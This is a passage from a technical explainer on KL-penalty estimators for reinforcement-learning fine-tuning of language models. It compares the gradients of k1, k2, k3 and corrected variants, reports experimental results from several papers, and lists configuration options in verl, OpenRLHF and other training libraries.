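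Zhang and colleagues correct GRPO by multiplying k3 by w and differentiating the product. Since ∇w = w ∇log π, the product rule gives

∇(w k3) = w k3 ∇log π + w ∇k3 = w (x + e⁻ˣ − 1 + 1 − e⁻ˣ) ∇log π = w x ∇log π.

This is the correct coefficient x, weighted for the older samples. On-policy, where w equals 1, differentiating through the ratio still supplies the missing score-function part. In the two-answer case, this part adds 0.019 to A's 0.075 and −0.467 to B's 1.200, giving the correct 0.094 and 0.733. With a stop-gradient on the ratio, the code still corrects for the age of the samples but again produces the forward-KL gradient.

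*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later model from the company that introduced GRPO, adopts this correction. At each token the penalty is

(π/π_old) × (π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1),

where every probability is that of the sampled token given its prefix. The report's stated reason is that plain k3 gives very large, unbounded weights to tokens that the policy makes much less likely than the reference policy does. The resulting noisy updates degrade the model's samples and destabilize training. Multiplying out the formula shows why the correction helps: the ratio π_ref/π, which causes the large weights, becomes π_ref/π_old. That is a constant, and its gradient is zero.

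A large importance ratio makes the update noisy, so Zhang and colleagues clip it, which adds some bias but makes training more stable. The ratio also requires both policies to choose from the same set of tokens. Generation software often excludes unlikely tokens, so *DeepSeek-V3.2* records the excluded tokens and applies the same exclusion to the policy during training.

For older samples, Tang and Munos mention the alternative of penalizing the squared log-ratio, of which k2 is the on-policy case. They describe it as the only penalty that leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever policy produced the samples. At the intended optimum, r(y) − βx is the same for every response. So if the reward and the penalty carry the same weights and the code subtracts the batch average from their difference, every sample's update is zero, no matter which policy produced the sample.

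### K3++, K4 and top-k KL

Zhang and Ba separate the two jobs that the importance ratio does. They define r = π/stop-gradient(π), which always equals 1 but has the derivative ∇log π. Two token-level losses follow:

K3++ = r × k3,

K4 = r × stop-gradient(x).

Both have the gradient x ∇log π, and their values are unbiased estimates of the KL, unlike the value of k2 in loss. For older samples, the code multiplies either one by the importance ratio, with a stop-gradient on the ratio, which gives the same gradient as the *DeepSeek-V3.2* formula.

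Their third proposal, top-k KL, reduces noise. An exact sum over the vocabulary requires storing a value for each of perhaps 130,000 to 260,000 tokens at every position. Top-k KL sums exactly over only the k most likely tokens (32 in the main experiments) and estimates the rest from one extra sampled token. A direct implementation has a biased gradient that moves probability out of the top k, so Zhang and Ba add a term whose value is zero but whose gradient cancels the bias.

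On the search task, all with a moving-average reference, their results were:

| Token-level penalty | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| k3 in loss | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL, unbiased | 36.4% |
| Top-k reverse KL, with the bias left in | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

The penalty with the correct reverse-KL gradient did only slightly better than k3. Top-k forward KL, a less noisy version of what k3 in the loss computes at each token, did much better, although it also used half the learning rate. Leaving the bias in the reverse version helped just as much, probably because it keeps the policy's choices more varied. On this task, reducing noise and preserving variety seem to have mattered more than the direction of the KL.

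All of these corrections are token-level. The ratio in the *DeepSeek-V3.2* formula covers only the current token, so its derivative restores that token's own score-function part but nothing for later tokens. The prefixes also still come from the older policy. Multiplying each token's penalty by the ratios of all tokens up through that token, and differentiating through the product, would fix both problems. In the two-token example, this gives the missing 0.092. But such products are unstable over long responses. For example, a thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000. FRPO avoids the long product by putting the cumulative sum in the advantage. Each token's update then uses only that token's ratio, so FRPO corrects for older samples only approximately.

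## What happens in training, and what practice has changed

Tang and Munos tested the gradients on language models in reward training, where the policy stays close to the reference policy, and in distillation, where it starts far away. Both tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the 7,500 training problems of MATH (a collection of competition mathematics problems) and 4 samples per gradient.

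### Close to the reference policy, and far from it

For the reward test, Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model, rewarding answers whose text matched the correct one, and plotted the training reward against the sequence-level KL. k1 in loss gave the least reward at a given KL, whatever the value of β. k3 in loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves at β = 0.001 and at other values of β.

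Tang and Munos suggest that the two directions of KL are almost equal when the policies are close. They expect that the two penalties might differ more in long training runs, which take the policy further from the reference, but they did not test this.

In the distillation experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference model. There was no reward, so the KL was the whole objective. With token-level gradients, the correct estimate steadily reduced the sequence-level KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress. The whole-sequence estimate reduced it faster than any token-level one, and the leave-one-out and cumulative estimates were faster still. Both errors therefore matter when the policy starts far from the reference.

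Plotting the reverse KL favours the correct gradient, which minimizes that quantity. The small model probably can't match the large one exactly, so different policies minimize the reverse and forward KL. Using k3 in the loss may have lowered the forward KL while the plotted reverse KL hardly moved. The test also doesn't show which small model would answer questions better.

### Which configurations train stably

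*A Comedy of Estimators*, published in December 2025, covers more configurations. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They sampled 5 responses per prompt and computed advantages with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other four responses from each response's reward.

k1 in loss should act like no penalty plus some noise, and several runs became unstable. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1 and at one smaller value, which the paper's text gives as 0.3 and a figure caption as 0.1. The noise grows with β, so Llama's failure at 0.05 but not at 0.1 suggests that chance played a part. Qwen's stable runs performed about as well as training without a penalty.

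When the researchers made four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen with k1 in the loss collapsed at every β they tested. Noise may not be the only reason, because after the first update the samples come from an older version of the model, and the gradient of k1 no longer averages to zero on them.

k3 in reward caused complete or partial collapse at every β in both models, which fits a penalty that pushes the policy away from the reference. k3 in loss trained stably despite its wrong gradient.

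The researchers then compared the two stable configurations after 250 steps. They used two mathematics tests as in-domain tasks and college physics, chemistry and biology questions as out-of-domain tasks. At β = 0.05, k1 in reward had these average relative gains over k3 in loss:

| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

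These are relative gains, so 19 percent would raise an accuracy of 40 percent to about 48 percent. Using k1 in the reward did better on every task with both models. But Qwen gained more on out-of-domain tasks and Llama gained more on in-domain tasks, so the results do not show that a correct gradient helps most on unfamiliar tasks.

k1 in reward has the correct direction of KL and includes the effect of each token on later ones, while k3 in loss lacks both, so this comparison also can't show which of the two errors matters more.

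A shorter experiment, with Qwen at β = 0.1 for 150 steps, put the penalty in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. k3 ruins training when it is only in the reward, but k3 in both places outperformed k3 in the loss alone. So did k1 in the reward and k1 in both places. k1 in the reward was best on mathematics and k3 in both places was best on the science questions, but these two have the same expected gradient, so the differences between them probably come from noise.

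### Older samples and normalized rewards

Large training systems often generate responses while the policy is being updated, which saves time, but the samples then come from an older policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The responses could lag about ten updates behind the policy, and β was 0.005.

Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward again scored higher in the final evaluations. None of the four penalties has an unbiased sequence-level gradient on such old samples. The result therefore supports using a penalty in asynchronous training, but it isn't a clean test of whether a correct gradient works better than a wrong one.

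Differences in reward normalization may explain why k1 in reward succeeded here, while Yao and colleagues saw collapses when they put the penalty in GRPO's reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but RLOO and Dr. GRPO, the variant used in the asynchronous runs, do not. If all responses to a prompt earn the same task reward, only the penalty varies within the group. Dividing by its small standard deviation then makes the advantages from tiny differences in KL as large as those from differences in task reward. k1 in reward is therefore safer with an algorithm that only subtracts a baseline.

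### A much stronger penalty

Liu and colleagues compared k1, k2 and k3 in the loss, using GRPO with fully on-policy updates. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,300 math prompts with β = 0.5 and repeated the comparison with the 7-billion-parameter version.

With the smaller model, k1 in loss was nearly indistinguishable from no penalty. With the larger one, the two runs began alike, but the run with k1 in loss later drifted further from the reference than the run without a penalty. k2 in loss kept both models closer to the reference than k3 in loss did, and the rewards varied less. The average benchmark scores, in percent, were:

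| Training | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

At this β, a working penalty roughly halved the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement in mathematics. In every column, k2 in loss, which has the correct token-level gradient, scored below k3 in loss, by at most 1.8 points. Liu and colleagues still prefer k2 because it is more stable and keeps the policy closer to the reference. Those are reasonable aims for a regularizer, but the benchmark results are not evidence that k2 makes a better model.

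### Why comparisons at equal β mislead

The three papers seem to disagree, but they did not all compare the penalties in the same way. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, the correct gradient scored higher than k3 in the loss. It scored slightly lower in Liu and colleagues' runs and about the same in Tang and Munos's reward test. The first two papers compared penalties at equal β, which does not keep the policy equally close to the reference policy under different penalties. Tang and Munos compared them at equal KL.

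A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a prompt has three answers that the reference policy finds equally likely, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The optimum for each penalty is:

| Penalty | β | Reverse KL at the optimum | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k3 in loss | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.937 |
| Correct gradient | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.997 |
| Correct gradient | 0.224 | 0.73 | 0.942 |

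At the same β, the correct gradient appears to raise reward by 6 points. Most of this apparent gain comes from letting the policy move further from the reference model, since the gain is only half a point at the same KL.

Some of the gain from k1 in reward may reflect a weaker penalty. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, k2 in loss held the policy closer to the reference policy and scored lower. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, accuracy fell as β rose, and the Qwen policy trained with k3 in loss had a lower forward KL and higher entropy than the one trained with k1 in reward. In both papers, the policy that seems to have moved less also scored lower.

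That explanation is plausible but unproven. k3 in loss targets the forward KL, so it should lower the forward KL even when the two penalties are equally strong. The researchers say the measurements do not directly explain the accuracy gap. A fairer test would tune β separately for each penalty and compare rewards at the same reverse KL, in runs long enough to take the policy far from the reference.

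All of these experiments also use rewards that a program can check. The error could matter more with a learned reward model, whose exploitation the penalty was originally meant to limit. Because k3's coefficient never exceeds 1, the pull from k3 in loss would barely strengthen as an exploit became more common.

### Options in training libraries

verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, now has an option called `k3+` that combines k3's value with k2's gradient. The code computes k3 as `forward_score` and k2 as `backward_score`, and returns

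`backward_score - backward_score.detach() + forward_score.detach()`.

In PyTorch, `.detach()` stops gradients from flowing through a term. The first two terms cancel in value, so the expression equals k3, but its gradient is k2's because only the first term has a derivative. A programmer can therefore monitor an unbiased estimate of the KL and still train on the correct token-level gradient, at least on-policy.

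Initially, any run that selected `k3+` crashed at the first training step that used the KL. MaxwellJryao (2026), in *[algo] fix*, explains that the code passed the name, including its plus sign, to a function that recognized only the names without it. The project merged a fix on 20 April 2026, along with a test that checks that `k3+` has exactly k2's gradient. The function's documentation and MaxwellJryao both refer to Schulman's post but do not credit Tang and Munos.

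The plus sign in `k3+` changes the derivative but not the value, so it helps only when the penalty is in the loss. One of MaxwellJryao's usage examples puts `k3+` in the reward, where the code uses the value and ignores the derivative. This is equivalent to using plain `k3` in the reward, which made training collapse in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

verl's plain k3 also differs from the formula, because the code caps its value at 10. Above the cap the derivative is zero. This happens when the policy makes a token more than about 14 times less likely than the reference policy does. The cap prevents the huge corrections that k3 can otherwise produce, but it also removes the penalty's pull on the tokens that the policy has suppressed most. With `k3+` the cap affects only the reported value, so those tokens still receive k2's gradient.

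According to verl's guide *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the KL loss is off by default, should be turned on for GRPO, and has a default coefficient of 0.001. Tang and Munos found no clear difference between using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient at that coefficient. The on-policy experiments that did show differences used coefficients at least 50 times as large, but the values are only roughly comparable because libraries average the loss in different ways.

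For users who prefer k1 in reward, *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings in three libraries:

| Library | Settings for k1 in reward |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

A fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss entirely.

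OpenRLHF also supports k2 in loss. Liu and colleagues say that the project merged their version, which the web version of their paper lists as code change 797. They also say that ProRL uses the same loss and periodically resets the reference policy. Each reset replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty limits only the drift since the last reset and the policy can keep improving. Resets also keep the log-ratios small, and k2 and k3 in loss differ least when the log-ratios are small.

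### Weaker penalties, or none

Many developers have avoided the problem by weakening or dropping the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can improve results in mathematics. Liu and colleagues' models likewise scored best on benchmarks without an effective penalty. DAPO, a training method related to GRPO, omits the penalty, which lets the policy move further from its starting point and saves the memory a reference model would need.

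Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes a recipe for GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes importance ratios over whole responses. The recipe sets β to zero, so the choice between k1, k2 and k3 has no effect on training. Because it reproduces the settings of the GSPO paper, it does not show what TRL recommends in general.

In *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, Lambert says that developers often dropped the KL penalty when training reasoning models, before they began training them to use tools at scale. He says regularization is now coming back, but to limit drift from the policy that generated the samples rather than from a fixed reference model.

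*DeepSeek-V3.2* estimates divergence both for its corrected KL penalty and to filter responses. The filter checks how far the current policy has moved from the one that generated each response. If a response has a negative advantage and the average log-ratio between the two policies exceeds a threshold, the training code leaves that response out of the reward part of the update. The code never differentiates the filter's estimate, because it only determines which responses to use.
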